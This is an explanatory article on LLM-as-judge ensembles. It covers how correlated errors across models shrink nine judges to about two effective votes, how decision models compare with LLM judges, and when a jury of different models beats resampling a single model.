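If one model keeps making the same mistake, the obvious remedy is to ask a different model. Buvanesh and colleagues tried this by having GPT-OSS-20B rank solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B. After 20 rounds of scoring, the share of misranked pairs fell from 17% to 7% on maths and from 23% to 13% on coding. The share of chosen solutions that were right rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% on coding.

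GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, though, so this may show only that a better judge makes fewer mistakes. A comparison with Gemma-4-E4B is more informative, because its bias on coding was about the same as Qwen's. Gemma was right and Qwen wrong on 7.7% of all pairs, while Qwen was right and Gemma wrong on 6.2%. Both were wrong on roughly 15%, about three times the 5% expected if their errors were independent. Gemma therefore repeated about two thirds of Qwen's errors.

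#### How nine judges become two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns this kind of overlap into a number. Suppose the errors of $k$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar{\phi}$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\big]$$

With $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

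$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five such judges would be equivalent to almost 2, and an unlimited number to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

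The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote of the nine judges with that of the best single judge and with the accuracy Kohli predicts for independent judges of the same ability. In the three inference tests, judges decide how sentences or events relate, and in RewardBench they decide which of two responses is better.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
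|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI, the main test) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Inference (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did no better than its best member on the main test and worse on the other three. A panel can still be a reasonable choice for a team without labelled data, because the team wouldn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main test, so the panel scored roughly 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average.

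Giving better judges more weight barely helped. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its known accuracy, and also tried a method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

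Weighting the judges' votes can settle disagreements, but it can't correct a wrong verdict that every judge shares. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items in the main test, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When the judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more correlated and the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The 94% prediction is probably too high to be a realistic target. Kohli allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, but an item that is easy for people can still be hard for every language model. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the judges were equivalent to only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 2.0 on RewardBench.

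#### Do judges of a different design make different mistakes?

Most LLM judges work in a similar way, so a judge built differently might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models" with LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human-labelled items. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text.

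The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev, one of the decision models, on 96.0% of the 84 graded-scale mistakes Jev was most confident about, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining judges in a jury never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Letting a decision model handle the items it was sure about and passing the rest to an LLM judge saved money but added at most 2.7 points of accuracy.

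Some of these mistakes may be due to the labels. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Whatever the cause, a team that wants verdicts to match human ones can't correct a misreading that all the judges share by adding another judge.

#### A jury that beat resampling

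*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results from mixing models, though for answering questions instead of judging. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A jury of four models from different companies, including Qwen3-235B, then solved the problem once each without seeing those solutions. The method selected the solution whose answer most of the four had reached.

| Test | Majority of Qwen's 12 solutions | Jury of four models | Perfect selector |
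|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad maths problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from only six problems, so the 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is stronger evidence. The gain on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance.

Liu attributes the jury's advantage to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different companies. By Kohli's formula, four samples from one model count as 1.3 independent votes, and four different models count as 1.7. The improvement is modest because the different models' errors were still far from independent.

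Some of the gain may instead have come from adding stronger models. In a related test on AIME 2024, where the four models simply voted on the answer, accuracy rose from 70% to about 77% when Liu removed either Qwen or DeepSeek. To separate the effect of ability from that of variety, Liu compared mixed panels with repeated samples from a single model, averaged over the same models. Mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

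Kohli's and Liu's results conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli compares a panel with its best member, while Liu compares a jury with repeated samples from one model. Liu also notes that a jury doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

A jury of different models should help less with pairwise comparisons than with maths problems, where models that are wrong can give different answers. In a two-way comparison, all the models that are wrong give the same verdict.

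Agreement between different models is still informative. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them disagreed. But if the judges made errors independently, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, and the actual rate was 9.1%.

Liu's jury had the same weakness outside maths. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. On one chemistry question, all four gave the energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Any of them would probably have used the same units if asked again.
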